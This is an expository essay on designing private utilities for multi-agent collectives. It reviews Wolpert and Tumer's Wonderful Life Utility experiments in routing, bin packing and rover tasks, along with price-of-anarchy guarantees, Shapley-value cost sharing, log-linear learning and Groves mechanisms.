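Adding links raised routing costs, an instance of Braess's paradox, in more than two thirds of the settings with shortest-path routing and in fewer than a fifth with the learners. The largest increase was 31 per cent with shortest-path routing and 7.5 per cent with the learners. In the Hex network under the heaviest load, the new link raised the routing cost per packet from 72.00 to 87.37 with shortest-path routing, but only to 73.41 with the learners, which had nearly learned to ignore the link.

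The paper's text doesn't always match its tables. The text reports six failures for shortest-path routing on the Bootes network and one for the learners, but the tables show seven and two. The text also gives the extra cost of shortest-path routing as up to 32 per cent, but the tables include a case of 41 per cent, so the discrepancies don't all favour WLU.

A more serious difficulty is that the learners had help. Wolpert and Tumer considered their learning algorithm crude, so they imitated a better one by letting a fully informed WLU router make some of the decisions. The setting that controls this, called *steering*, runs from 0 (pure learning) to 1 (full knowledge), and it was 0.5 for all the results in the table. Without steering, the learners did about as well as shortest-path routing on the Hex network and worse on the Ray network, where routers had more choices to make. On the other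 two networks they needed very little steering. The paper's claim that the learners won despite having less information is therefore only partly true.

Neither study included a team game. With full knowledge, a router that maximised G would make the same choices as one that maximised WLU. So the comparisons with equal knowledge are good evidence that routers should consider the delay they cause to others. But they don't test whether WLU is easier to learn than G, which was the reason for inventing WLU.

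### Search problems

Designers can also use a collective to solve an optimisation problem, by making each variable of the problem an agent. In one such task, which the physicists Damien Challet and Neil Johnson had proposed, a manufacturer has a batch of faulty measuring devices and wants a subset whose errors cancel. If device j has the error aⱼ, and nⱼ is 1 when the device is in the subset and 0 otherwise, the aim is to minimise

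|Σ nⱼaⱼ| / Σ nⱼ.

If four thermometers have errors of +5, −2, −3 and +9 tenths of a degree, the average of the first three is exactly right because their errors cancel. Anyone can find that subset by checking all fifteen, but a thousand thermometers have about 10³⁰¹ subsets, too many to check.

Tumer and Wolpert gave each device an agent that chose whether to take part. In each 200-step run, the agents chose at random for the first 20 steps and then gradually switched to learning. With 100 devices, AU did best and the team game did poorly. A simple search program, which generated a new selection at each step and kept it if it beat the best so far, scored between the two.

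With 1,000 devices, AU's advantage over the search had grown to as much as a factor of twenty. WLU's results, like those of the team game and the search, improved with the number of devices only at about the rate of random selection. Tumer and Wolpert don't explain why WLU gained so little, although they expect it to be much easier to learn than G.

The factor of twenty compares methods after equal numbers of steps, but the steps involve very different amounts of calculation. The search calculates the world utility once per step, or 200 times in a run. AU also requires the world utility for the choice each agent didn't make, which adds about 200,000 values per run with 1,000 agents. Each takes little calculation here, since only two sums change. But a search program could also use these values, by testing the effect of adding or removing each device and making the most helpful change. Tumer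 and Wolpert didn't try such a program, so we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from the learning agents and how much from the extra information.

In bin packing, WLU agents used far fewer bins than simulated annealing after 200 steps. Wolpert and colleagues found that 72 per cent of runs combining WLU with annealing ended within one bin of the best result, as did 64 per cent of runs using WLU alone. No runs using annealing alone or the team game did so. The combined method was less reliable than these figures suggest, because its worst run used eight bins, one more than the worst run of annealing alone.

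Wolpert and colleagues say that their method is up to a thousand times faster than annealing, but this figure is an extrapolation. They ran annealing for 15,000 steps, and it did not reach the result that WLU had at step 200. They then extended its progress in a straight line and calculated that it would need more than a thousand times as many steps as WLU. They call this estimate optimistic for annealing, since progress usually slows down.

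Their annealing program also made unusually large moves. At the start of a run, each item had a 25 per cent chance of moving to a random bin, so with twenty items an average proposal moved five. The program moved fewer items later in the run. An ordinary annealing program would move or swap one or two items at a time, which makes it easier to improve a packing that is already fairly good.

In practice, programmers rarely use annealing to pack bins. A common method is to take the items from largest to smallest and put each into the first bin with room for it. If the items fit into two bins, this method never uses more than three, and it needs no learning. Wolpert and colleagues acknowledge that their method will rarely be the best for a particular task. They intended it for very large problems about which the designer knows little, and it would be fairer to judge it on those.

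In a third task, 100 simulated people each choose three of four music formats. They are happier with a format if they like it, if their friends use it and if many people use it, because wide use makes music in that format cheaper. WLU improved total happiness about a hundred times faster than annealing. It also beat a method that Wolpert and colleagues describe as essentially the Groves mechanism from economics, and they take this as evidence of a shortcoming in economic methods.

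But that rival utility is also a WLU, with a different clamp. It compares the actual outcome with one in which the person uses no formats, while the winning version compares it with one in which she uses all four. Someone who uses three formats is closer to using four than to using none, so the result agrees with the bar and rover experiments, in which a clamp near the agent's typical behaviour worked best.

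When Wolpert and Tumer write of improvements by "orders of magnitude", they usually mean the time taken to reach a given G, often compared with a team game that was bound to perform poorly at that size. The gain in quality can be much smaller. After 200 steps, the bin-packing agents were using a little over half as many bins as annealing. In the device task, however, the factor of twenty refers to the quality of the result.

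### When several agents must act together

WLU can fail completely in tasks where no agent achieves anything alone. Suppose three rovers each choose one of ten sites. One site has a rock worth 10 that only three rovers together can lift. If any one rover is removed, G is 0, so WLU subtracts nothing and each rover's private utility is G, as in a team game.

A rover that goes to the right site earns a reward only if the other two go there as well. If they choose at random, this happens once in a hundred tries. If the rock needed five rovers, it would happen once in ten thousand. Otherwise the right site gives zero reward, like the wrong ones, so a rover may well stop choosing it before the others go there. The utility is still factored, but the agents almost never receive a reward to learn from. Researchers call such tasks *tightly coupled*.

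Aida Rahmattalabi, Jen Jen Chung, Mitchell Colby and Kagan Tumer proposed a repair called D++ in 2016. WLU imagines the collective without the agent. D++ imagines it with n extra copies of the agent, and divides the gain among them:

D++ᵢ(z, n) = [G(z with n copies of agent i added) − G(z)] / n.

A rover alone at the rock gets no reward for adding one imagined copy of itself, because two rovers can't lift the rock. Two copies would make three rovers, which is enough, so the rover gets 10/2 = 5. Once one real partner has joined, a single copy is enough and the reward rises to 10. When all three rovers are there, further copies add nothing, and the method uses the ordinary difference utility, which is also 10. The rewards now lead the rovers towards the rock one at a time.

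This repair gives up factoredness. Suppose another site has a pebble worth 2 that one rover can carry. A rover that fetches it gets 2 and raises G by 2. A rover that waits alone at the rock gets 5 and adds nothing to G, so it will go on waiting even if its partners never come. The designer must also be able to calculate G for more agents than exist. And the copies are a good guide only if the missing partners would do what this agent does, which isn't the case when a task needs one rover to dig and another to hold a lamp.

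Somdeb Majumdar, Shauharda Khadka and colleagues took another approach in 2020, in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination*. Each agent learns basic skills from a simple reward of its own, such as one for getting closer to a site. These rewards need not agree with G, so selection among teams has to supply that agreement. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of whole teams, scores them by G alone and breeds from the best. The drawback is that the designer must run many teams instead of one.

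### Who else has tried it?

Tumer and Agogino came closer to a practical task by simulating air traffic. In *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management* (2007), they used FACET, a NASA simulator that the American aviation authorities and industry also use. They assigned an agent to each of a number of fixed points that aircraft fly through, and the agent decided how far apart the aircraft passing its point should be. The designer can choose these agents' private utilities freely because the points, unlike pilots or controllers, have no aims of their own.

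In simulated air traffic, agents with individually designed rewards reduced congestion by up to 45 per cent compared with agents in a team game, and by up to 67 per cent compared with a Monte Carlo method that tries out random settings. Tumer and Agogino describe the Monte Carlo method as current industry practice, which makes it a more relevant baseline than annealing is for bin packing. But both figures are for the most favourable case, and the simulated aircraft did as the agents told them.

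Other groups have since applied difference utilities to their own tasks. Patrick Mannion and colleagues in Galway, for example, applied them to scheduling electricity generators, and deep-learning researchers have adapted the idea for neural networks. These studies don't check the original figures, and independent replications of the routing, device and bin-packing experiments are hard to find.

Systems in practical use are also hard to find. In 1999 Wolpert and Tumer listed power grids, chemical plants and road traffic among the possible applications, but described their successes up to then as "in artificial domains". All the experiments described here are simulations. Both routing studies end with plans for tests on larger networks with commercial simulators, and in both the traffic came from a few sources at a steady rate. A network operator would want to know what happens when the load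 changes suddenly, a router fails or a neighbouring network keeps using shortest paths.

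## Does agreement with the world utility guarantee a good outcome?

Even perfectly factored private utilities can leave a collective at a very poor joint move. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the world utility G is 100 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and 0 if they differ. If both choose 0, either agent would lower G from 1 to 0 by switching alone. A factored utility falls whenever the agent's own change lowers G, so neither agent switches. Both choosing 0 is therefore an equilibrium of every factored design, including the team game, the Wonderful Life Utility and the Aristocrat Utility.

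The *price of anarchy* is the ratio of G at the worst equilibrium to the highest attainable G, so 1 is perfect and lower is worse. In this game it is 0.01, and replacing the 100 with a million would make it 0.000001. So factoredness alone does not guarantee any fixed fraction of the highest attainable G.

Learning agents don't always end up at the worst equilibrium. If an agent expects its partner to choose 1 with probability p, choosing 1 gives an expected G of 100p and choosing 0 gives 1 − p, so 1 is better whenever p is above 1/101. Agents that start by choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability will therefore find the good equilibrium, but agents that have settled on 0 will stay there if they try 1 less than once in 101 rounds.

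### Maxima along one axis at a time

Wolpert describes an equilibrium of a factored collective as a maximum of G along each agent's coordinate separately. Such a point need not be a true local maximum, where no small change raises G, even a change involving several agents.

For example, suppose two agents set dials x and y between 0 and 1, and G = 4xy − x² − y². At (0, 0), G is 0. If only the first agent turns its dial, G falls to −x², and if only the second does, G falls to −y². But if both turn their dials by the same amount t, G rises to 2t², which reaches 2 at (1, 1). So (0, 0) is an equilibrium but not a local maximum of G.

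That trap is easy to escape. If the second dial slips to 0.1, the first agent's best setting is 0.2, the second agent's best reply is then 0.4, the first's is 0.8, and soon both dials are at 1. In the game with two choices, small slips are impossible, so one agent has to make the full change and keep it until the other follows.

### Potential games

In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined a *potential game* as one in which a single function Φ of the joint move records every agent's gain or loss from changing its own move:

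gᵢ(a, z₋ᵢ) − gᵢ(b, z₋ᵢ) = Φ(a, z₋ᵢ) − Φ(b, z₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, all its moves a and b, and all moves z₋ᵢ of the others. Agents that selfishly improve their own utilities one at a time are then climbing Φ together, whether or not anyone knows it.

Selfish play in the ten-player bar has a potential, which is the sum over both nights of exp(−1/2) + exp(−2/2) + … + exp(−x/2), where x is that night's attendance. When a player switches nights, the potential changes by exactly as much as her own enjoyment.

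| Split | Potential of selfish play | G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 1.531 | 0.067 |
| 1 and 9 | 2.131 | 0.707 |
| 2 and 8 | 2.488 | 0.882 |
| 3 and 7 | 2.692 | 0.881 |
| 4 and 6 | 2.798 | 0.840 |
| 5 and 5 | 2.830 | 0.821 |

The players climb steadily to an even split, but the hill they are climbing isn't G.

When only one agent changes its move, its WLU changes by exactly as much as G, because the term subtracted from G does not depend on that agent's move. This is true of every difference utility, and it meets the definition of a potential with Φ = G.

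One-at-a-time improvement must therefore end at an equilibrium if there are finitely many joint moves. Each improving change raises G, so the collective can never return to a joint move it has left. It must eventually stop, and it can only stop where no agent has an improving change. The argument also works for factored utilities that aren't difference utilities, because the agent's gain has the same sign as the change in G, though its size may differ.

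The argument puts no useful limit on how long this takes. For the ten-player bar, counting the 1,024 joint moves shows only that play must end within 1,023 improvements, but it never takes more than three. The argument also doesn't show how good the final equilibrium will be. In the game with two choices, agents that begin at 0 are already at an equilibrium and stay there.

### A guarantee of one half

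For a broad class of world utilities, every equilibrium is at least half as good as the optimum. The result comes from Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*. It applies when each agent's move adds something to a common pool, such as the sites that a rover observes, and G satisfies two conditions:

- Adding a contribution never lowers G.
- Returns diminish, so a contribution adds no more to a large pool than it would to a smaller pool contained in it.

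We also take G to be 0 when nobody contributes. Each agent's private utility is how much G would fall without its contribution. This is the null-move WLU, which game theorists and control engineers usually call the *marginal contribution* utility.

Let z be any equilibrium and o the best joint move. The proof uses a joint move in which every agent makes both its move from z and its move from o. This is impossible in practice, but designers also use impossible joint moves of this kind in clamping.

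1. G(o) is no higher than G for z and o combined, because extra contributions never lower G.
2. Start from z and add the agents' optimal moves one by one. Agent i's optimal move, oᵢ, adds no more than it would add to z₋ᵢ, which is a smaller pool. That amount is the private utility agent i would get by switching to oᵢ.
3. Since z is an equilibrium, switching doesn't pay, so this amount is at most gᵢ(z). Adding up over the agents gives G(o) ≤ G(z) + Σgᵢ(z).
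4. Now build z from nothing, one agent at a time. Each agent adds at least as much on arrival as it would if it came last, and gᵢ(z) is what it adds when it comes last. So Σgᵢ(z) ≤ G(z).

Together these give G(o) ≤ 2G(z).

The proof requires only that each private utility is at least the agent's marginal contribution and that the private utilities add up to no more than G. The same bound therefore covers other designs, such as splitting the value of a site equally among the rovers there. *Multi-Round Cooperative Search Games with Multiple Players* (2018) repeats the argument for a group of searchers and extends it to approximate equilibria, so a similar bound holds when learning is imperfect. If no agent can multiply its utility by more than 1 + ε on its own, the group gets at least 1/(2 + ε) of the optimum.

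No bound better than one half is possible for marginal contributions. Suppose two rovers each observe one site, and G is the total value of the sites that at least one rover observes. Sites A, B and C are worth 99, 100 and 1. Rover 1 can reach A or B, and rover 2 can reach B or C. The best joint move sends rover 1 to A and rover 2 to B, for a total of 199. But suppose rover 1 is at B and rover 2 is at C. Rover 1 gets 100 and would get only 99 by moving to A. Rover 2 gets 1 and would get 0 by moving to B, which rover 1 already observes. Neither moves, so G stays at 101, about 51 per cent of the optimum. As the value of A approaches 100 and that of C approaches 0, the ratio of G to the optimum approaches one half.

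Many collectives don't meet the theorem's conditions. The game with two choices has increasing returns, because one agent's choice of 1 is useful only if the other also chooses 1. Tightly coupled tasks, such as lifting a rock that needs three rovers, also have increasing returns. The ten-player bar violates the other condition, because a third person on a quiet night lowers G.

### Choosing utilities for the worst equilibrium

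The three-site example goes wrong because rover 2 gets nothing for going to B, although its arrival would push rover 1 towards A. If the designer instead gives rover 2 a partial reward of 41.8 for sharing B, it moves there from C, and G falls from 101 to 100. Rover 1, which now also gets 41.8 at B, does better at A, so it moves there and G rises to 199.

One move raised Rover 2's private utility but lowered G, so these utilities are not factored. The collective escaped the poor equilibrium because of that disagreement.

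Martin Gairing's *Covering Games* (2009) derives the best partial rewards for problems of this type. If j agents choose a site of value v, each gets v·f(j), and the designer chooses the numbers f(1), f(2) and so on before knowing the sites or who can reach them. Marginal contribution corresponds to f(1) = 1 and f(j) = 0 for every larger j. If up to ten agents may share a site, Gairing's rule begins 1, 0.418, 0.254, 0.180 and ends at 0.065. As the maximum number of agents per site grows, the guarantee approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent of the optimum, instead of one half. No centralised algorithm that runs in a reasonable time can guarantee more for these problems unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

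Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, give the exact guarantee for every rule in which f never rises. It is 1/(1 + χ), where χ is the largest of

f(1) − f(2), 2f(2) − f(3), 3f(3) − f(4), …, (k − 1)f(k),

and k is the largest number of agents that can share a site. The formula comes from comparing an equilibrium with the optimum, as in Vetta's proof. Take a site where j agents sit at the equilibrium and which one other agent would visit at the optimum. A large j·f(j) keeps the occupants crowded together when some could be covering other sites, and a small f(j + 1) keeps out the newcomer.

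Raising f(2) therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. For marginal contribution, the first term is 1, which gives a guarantee of 1/2. Gairing's rule makes both terms about 0.582, which gives a guarantee of 1/1.582, or about 0.632.

All these terms are linear in the values of f, so a computer can find the best rule by *linear programming*, a standard method that handles thousands of unknowns. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden extended this approach in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) to problems in which the value of each resource depends in any given way on how many agents use it. Although there are infinitely many sets of resources and options, the worst possible game can be found because comparing an equilibrium with an optimum requires only three facts about each resource besides its value: how many agents use it only at the equilibrium, how many only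 at the optimum, and how many at both. With ten agents there are 285 such combinations. The program calculates how much value to put on each, which gives both the exact guarantee and an example of the worst game.

They also found that smoothness, the usual technique for bounding the price of anarchy, gives bounds that are too pessimistic to use for choosing utilities. The second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* treats the price of anarchy as an approximation ratio, since any algorithm that finds an equilibrium of the designed game has the same guarantee.

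These guarantees are for the worst possible game, so the rule with the better guarantee may still do worse on the designer's actual task.

### What the better guarantee costs

Suppose ten rovers can all reach a site worth 100, and nine of them can each also reach a site of their own worth 6.4. The total is highest, at 157.6, when one rover goes to the shared site and the other nine go to their own. If each rover's private utility is its marginal contribution, the rovers choose this arrangement. Under Gairing's rule, the tenth rover at the shared site still gets about 6.5, which is more than 6.4, so all ten go there and G is 100. This is the only equilibrium, so better learning won't raise G.

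The ratio of G at the best equilibrium to its optimal value is the *price of stability*. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that, in covering problems, a designer can't raise the guarantee for the worst equilibrium above one half without lowering the guarantee for the best. The table applies their formulas to several rules, with at most ten agents at a site.

| Rule | Share of a site's value for each of 1, 2, 3 agents | Worst equilibrium, at least | Best equilibrium, at least |
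|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Compromise | 1, 0.333, 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Gairing's rule | 1, 0.418, 0.254 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Equal split | 1, 0.5, 0.333 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The compromise is the best available rule for a designer who requires 0.60 in the worst case. An equal split, perhaps the most natural rule, is worse than Gairing's in both columns.

The trade-off applies when each agent knows only the values of its own sites and how many other agents are at each one. Ramaswamy and colleagues show that giving agents one more piece of information removes the trade-off. Each agent compares the most valuable site it could have to itself with the most valuable empty site that a chain of agents could reach, where each agent in the chain occupies a site that the next could use. If the first site is at least as valuable as the second, the agent follows marginal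 contribution; otherwise it follows Gairing's rule.

In the three-site example, rover 2 at C learns that a site worth 99 is empty further along the chain, so it switches to Gairing's rule and moves to B, and rover 1 moves to A. Once every worthwhile site in the chain is occupied, the agents return to marginal contribution and stay where they are. The guarantees are then 0.63 for the worst equilibrium and 1 for the best. Giving every agent the value of G, as in the team game, still guarantees only one half.

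A designer may also care about performance before play reaches an equilibrium. If rovers enter an empty field one at a time and each takes the site with the largest marginal contribution, they achieve at least half the optimum after one round. *Optimal Utility Design of Greedy Algorithms in Resource Allocation Games* (2022) finds another trade-off in covering problems, where the rules that perform best after one round are not those that perform best at the worst equilibrium.

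### Sharing out exactly G

In *Distributed Welfare Games*, Marden and Wierman (2013) treat utility design as dividing each resource's contribution to G among the agents that use it. Economists call a division rule budget-balanced if the shares add up to exactly that contribution. Marginal contributions usually don't add up this way. Suppose detecting a fire is worth 100, and two sensors detect it with independent probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. Together they are worth 90, because both miss the fire one time in ten. Without the first sensor the value would be 50, and without the second it would be 80, so their marginal contributions are 40 and 10, which leaves 40 of the 90 unassigned.

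The *Shapley value* divides the whole 90. Each agent gets the amount it adds on arrival, averaged over every possible order of arrival. The first sensor adds 80 if it arrives first and 40 if it arrives second, so it gets 60. The second sensor adds 50 if it arrives first and 10 if it arrives second, so it gets 30.

Simpler ways of dividing the total can leave the agents with no equilibrium. Suppose a useful rover earns 10 at either of two sites, a useless rover earns nothing alone, and they split the proceeds equally whenever they are at the same site. The useless rover moves to the useful one's site to get 5, the useful one moves away to get its 10 back, and this repeats forever. The Shapley value gives the useless rover 0 at either site, so it has no reason to follow.

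Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing*, consider a designer who knows how each resource contributes to G but not which resources the agents will face or which ones each can choose. They prove that if the designer's rule must share out exactly G and always leave at least one equilibrium without randomised play, it has to be a Shapley value, possibly a weighted one. Weights let some agents take larger shares or have priority over others. Earlier researchers had proved this only for one particularly awkward world utility, but their proof covers every world utility of this form.

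They also show that, without exact sharing, every rule that guarantees an equilibrium is a weighted Shapley value of some function W′, which may differ from the true contribution. For example, marginal contribution at a site worth 1 gives a rover 1 if it is alone and 0 if other rovers are there. The Shapley value would give the same payoffs at a fictitious site worth 1 with one rover and 0 with two. Gairing's rule similarly divides a fictitious site worth 1 with one rover and 0.836 with two.

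All these rules produce potential games or close variants of them, so a designer who wants guaranteed equilibria has to use games of this kind. The choice is narrow, even though many other games have equilibria, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible set of resources and options. A designer who knows more about the task has more freedom. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues cite work by Marden and Wierman on settings where each agent uses only one resource and other exact-sharing rules also work.

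Exact sharing has two further drawbacks. First, with 20 different sensors at one site, the Shapley value requires calculating each sensor's contribution to 524,288 possible groups, while its marginal contribution requires only two values of G. Second, for some world utilities with diminishing returns, any choice of weights leaves some games in which even the best equilibrium reaches only half the optimum. Designers of programs have little reason to accept these drawbacks, because the programs' rewards don't have to come out of a real budget.

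The Shapley value can still have a better worst case than marginal contribution. In *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation*, Marden and Roughgarden study a game with the same layout as the three-site example, in which a site's value grows with the square root of the number of agents there. The worst equilibrium reaches 71 per cent of the optimum under marginal contribution, and is guaranteed to reach about 77 per cent under the Shapley value, which here is an equal split.

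### When agents can't observe one another

All the guarantees so far assume that an agent knows how many others share its resources. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) extends the linear programs to cases where each agent can observe only some of the others. It finds that marginal contribution is the best rule for covering problems when some agents observe no others.

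*Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) shows that a single missing link can limit the guarantee for covering problems to half the optimum. In a small example, rover 1 can reach only site A, worth 100. Rover 2 can reach A or site B, worth 99, but can't observe rover 1. Whatever f the designer chooses, rover 2 gets the reward for being alone at either site, so it chooses A. G is then 100, instead of the 199 it would be if rover 2 chose B.

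Gairing's advantage therefore disappears, and marginal contribution, which guarantees half of the best possible world utility with full information, becomes hard to improve on. Singh and Brown prove that marginal contribution is still optimal if, in every pair of agents, at least one can observe the other. In their numerical examples with diminishing returns, utilities designed for full information also stayed close to the best possible after links failed.

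For world utilities with increasing returns, the best rule ignores the other agents and gives each agent the full value of a resource, as if it were alone there. Singh and Brown prove that no rule based on counting the visible agents has a better guarantee, regardless of which agents can observe which others.

The guarantee may be weak. Suppose j agents at a site produce j². Ten agents that start at ten separate sites produce a total of 10, but together at an eleventh site they could produce 100. Under every rule of this type, the first agent to move there gets what it had before, so it has no reason to move. The worst equilibrium therefore produces a tenth of the optimum, and the rule of ignoring the other agents is best only because no rule of this type can do better.

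The guarantees for partial observation don't cover every game. When agents observe different parts of the collective, some games have no equilibrium without randomised play. Singh and Brown leave those games out, so a designer can't use their figures to predict what the agents would do in them.

### How agents can find the best equilibrium

With WLU the best joint move is always an equilibrium, so a designer could keep WLU and look for a learning rule that finds it. *Log-linear learning* is such a rule. In each round, one randomly chosen agent reconsiders its move while the others keep theirs. It chooses each of its possible moves with probability proportional to exp(β × utility), where β is 1 divided by the temperature T. A large β means little experimenting. Other learning rules can reach an equilibrium of a potential game, but *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium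 in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) states that only log-linear learning is known to reach the best one.

In the long run the collective spends time at each joint move z in proportion to exp(βG(z)). To see why, suppose joint moves z and z′ differ only in agent i's move. When agent i reconsiders, the odds of choosing z′ over z are exp(β[gᵢ(z′) − gᵢ(z)]), which under WLU equals exp(β[G(z′) − G(z)]). If the collective already spends its time in those proportions, it passes from z to z′ exactly as often as from z′ to z. This is true for every such pair, so the proportions never change. As β grows, the collective spends almost all its time at the joint moves with the highest G.

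For Gairing's rule, the same calculation gives the outcome with the highest potential, which may not have the highest G. Log-linear learning therefore works better with marginal contribution than with Gairing's rule, even though Gairing's rule was designed to avoid the poor equilibria that are marginal contribution's weakness.

The difficulty is how long the collective takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. If G is changed to 50 when both agents choose 0 in the earlier game with two choices, β must be about 0.092 for the collective to spend about 99 per cent of its time at the better equilibrium. An agent at the poorer equilibrium then leaves it about once in every hundred times it reconsiders its choice, which is fast enough.

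Now let G be 99 when both choose 0. The two equilibria are so close in value that β must be about 4.6 to keep the collective at the better one 99 per cent of the time. But the agents must still pass through a joint move with G = 0 to leave the poorer one, and at that β an agent makes the required move only about once in 10¹⁹⁸ choices. Staying at the poorer equilibrium loses only one per cent of G, so a sensible designer would accept a lower β and a less exact result.

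Log-linear learning can take much longer in larger collectives. Maddux and colleagues prove the first bound that covers all potential games on the time it takes to bring G within a chosen distance ε of the optimum. For a fixed game, the bound grows only as a power of 1/ε, but it grows exponentially with the number of agents. With ten agents, four moves each, G scaled between 0 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound exceeds 10⁷⁰ rounds if the best and second-best values of G are less than 0.1 apart. The true time may be far shorter. But no better proof can remove the exponential growth in general if, as computer scientists believe, some of the optimisation problems that a potential can encode are intractable.

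Some kinds of structure in the task make the problem easier. In the ten-player bar, only the attendance matters, so the 1,024 joint moves produce just 11 distinct outcomes. Borowski and Marden (2015), in *Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games*, modify log-linear learning for games in which agents belong to a few populations and respond only to each population's total behaviour. The convergence time then grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

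An agent in standard log-linear learning must also know the utility of every move available to it. Maddux and colleagues prove similar bounds for a version in which the agent compares its current move with only one alternative, and for agents with slightly noisy utilities.

A designer who can't wait may be able to add agents instead. Marden and Roughgarden compare the worst equilibrium of an enlarged group with the original group's optimum. For a covering problem with an equal split, where all agents have the same options, their bound implies that doubling the number of agents guarantees at least two thirds of the original optimum at any equilibrium, and tripling it guarantees at least three quarters.

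## What changes when the agents have preferences of their own?

An engineer can give a router she owns any private utility, because the router has no goals until somebody programs it. If ten firms own the routers, each firm already wants profit, and the engineer can only change what it earns from each choice. She also has to ask the firms what carrying a packet costs them, and they may gain by lying. Economists call designing rules for such agents *mechanism design*.

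### Private information and truthful reports

Suppose agent i values outcome a at vᵢ(a), measured in money, and her payoff is this value minus what she pays. Only she knows vᵢ. In the simplest kind of mechanism, the agents report their values to a centre, which chooses an outcome and charges each agent according to a fixed rule. A mechanism is *truthful* if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

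Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* begins with an auction of one item, which should go to the bidder who values it most. If the highest bidder gets it free, everyone exaggerates. If she pays her own bid, everyone bids less than the item is worth to them. William Vickrey's solution was to charge the winner the second-highest bid, so her own bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. A bidder who values the item at 70 can then safely bid 70, because she wins exactly when the price is below 70.

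Payments are essential here. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that without payments, the only voting rule that never gives anyone a reason to lie is one that lets a single voter dictate the result, provided that voters may rank three or more candidates in any order and every candidate can win.

### The Groves payment

Vickrey's idea extends to any decision for which G is the sum of the agents' values. The centre picks the outcome a\* with the highest sum of reported values and charges agent i

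pᵢ = hᵢ(v₋ᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a\*),

where v₋ᵢ is the other agents' reports and hᵢ is any function of them. This is the Groves payment, which Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, devised for the divisions of a large firm. If the others report truthfully, the agent's payoff is

vᵢ(a\*) − pᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ(a\*) − hᵢ(v₋ᵢ) = G(a\*) − hᵢ(v₋ᵢ).

The agent's move is her report, and hᵢ does not depend on it, so her payoff is a difference utility.

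Truthful reporting is best for her even if the others lie. Her payoff is her true value for the outcome plus the others' reported values, minus hᵢ, which doesn't depend on the outcome. If she reports truthfully, the centre picks the outcome that maximises the sum of those values, so lying can't give her more.

The usual choice of hᵢ is the highest total value the others could have had without her. She then pays for the harm her presence does to them.

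For example, a town can build a bridge for 100, and three residents value it at 50, 40 and 30. The centre treats the cost as a fourth agent with a value of −100, so building gives G = 20 and not building gives G = 0.

| Resident | Value of the bridge | Total value to the other two | Payment | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| Ben | 40 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Carla | 30 | 90 | 10 | 20 |

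The others' values add up to 70, which is 30 short of the cost, so Ana pays 30. If she understated her value as 35, the town would still build the bridge and she would still pay 30. If she claimed 25, the town would not build it and she would lose her net gain of 20. If Carla valued the bridge at only 5 but claimed 30, the town would build it, and she would pay 10 and be worse off by 5.

These payoffs resemble the Wonderful Life Utility with the null move, except that the centre chooses the best outcome again without each resident instead of leaving everything else unchanged.

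Groves payments make utilities factored, and they also spare each agent from having to learn about the others. Ana doesn't need to know anything about Ben or Carla, because her best report is the same whatever they say. This is possible because the centre collects all the reports and does the coordination itself. In the fifty pairs of agents that choose left or right, by contrast, even an agent with a perfect difference utility has to find out what its partner does.

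Wolpert and Tumer wanted to avoid this centralised computation. *Computational Mechanism Design* describes the tension between incentives, computation and communication. With many agents and outcomes, finding a\* may be too hard, and an approximate answer can remove the incentive to report truthfully. If the centre's program misses a better outcome, an agent may gain by misreporting its preferences to steer the program towards that outcome.

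### Deficits and collusion

The three residents pay 60 for a bridge that costs 100, so the town has to cover the other 40. A fixed fee of 14 from each resident would be enough this time, but they would owe it even when the town didn't build, and some might refuse to take part.

Private trade has the same problem. If a seller values a painting at 30 and a buyer values it at 70, Groves payments charge the buyer 30 and give the seller 70, so somebody else has to supply the remaining 40. Nisan explains that such shortfalls are unavoidable in both settings.

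The payments can also be expensive for someone buying a route through a network. Suppose the cheapest route has two links, each with a different owner and a cost of 1, and the only alternative costs 10. If either link were removed, the buyer would have to use the alternative, so each owner is paid 10 minus the other link's cost of 1. Each gets 9, and the buyer pays 18 for a route that costs its owners 2.

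The mechanism's truthfulness means that no resident gains by lying alone, but a group can gain by lying together. Suppose the three residents value the bridge at only 5 each, so that building it would make G = −85. If Ana and Ben both claim 100, the town builds the bridge and loses 100, because nobody pays anything when the other two residents' claims are enough to justify building it. Neither Ana nor Ben has a reason to break the agreement, since either one's payoff would still be 5 after going back to the truth.

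### Teams with one goal and different information

*Team theory*, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed from the 1950s onwards, removes the conflict of interest but keeps the private information. All the members want to maximize the same G, but each must act on different information. The problem is to choose rules for what each member should observe, tell the others and do.

For example, two sellers in different towns take orders for one workshop. The first order costs 20 to fill and the second costs another 30. Each seller receives one offer, which is equally likely to be 40 or 26. Each must accept or refuse it without knowing the other's offer.

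| Rule | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| Both accept every offer | 16 |
| Both accept only 40 | 17.5 |
| One accepts every offer, the other only 40 | 18 |
| They tell each other their offers before deciding | 19 |

The sellers are identical and want the same thing, yet the best plan without communication gives them different rules. A telephone call between them is worth at most 1, so they should not make the call if it costs more.

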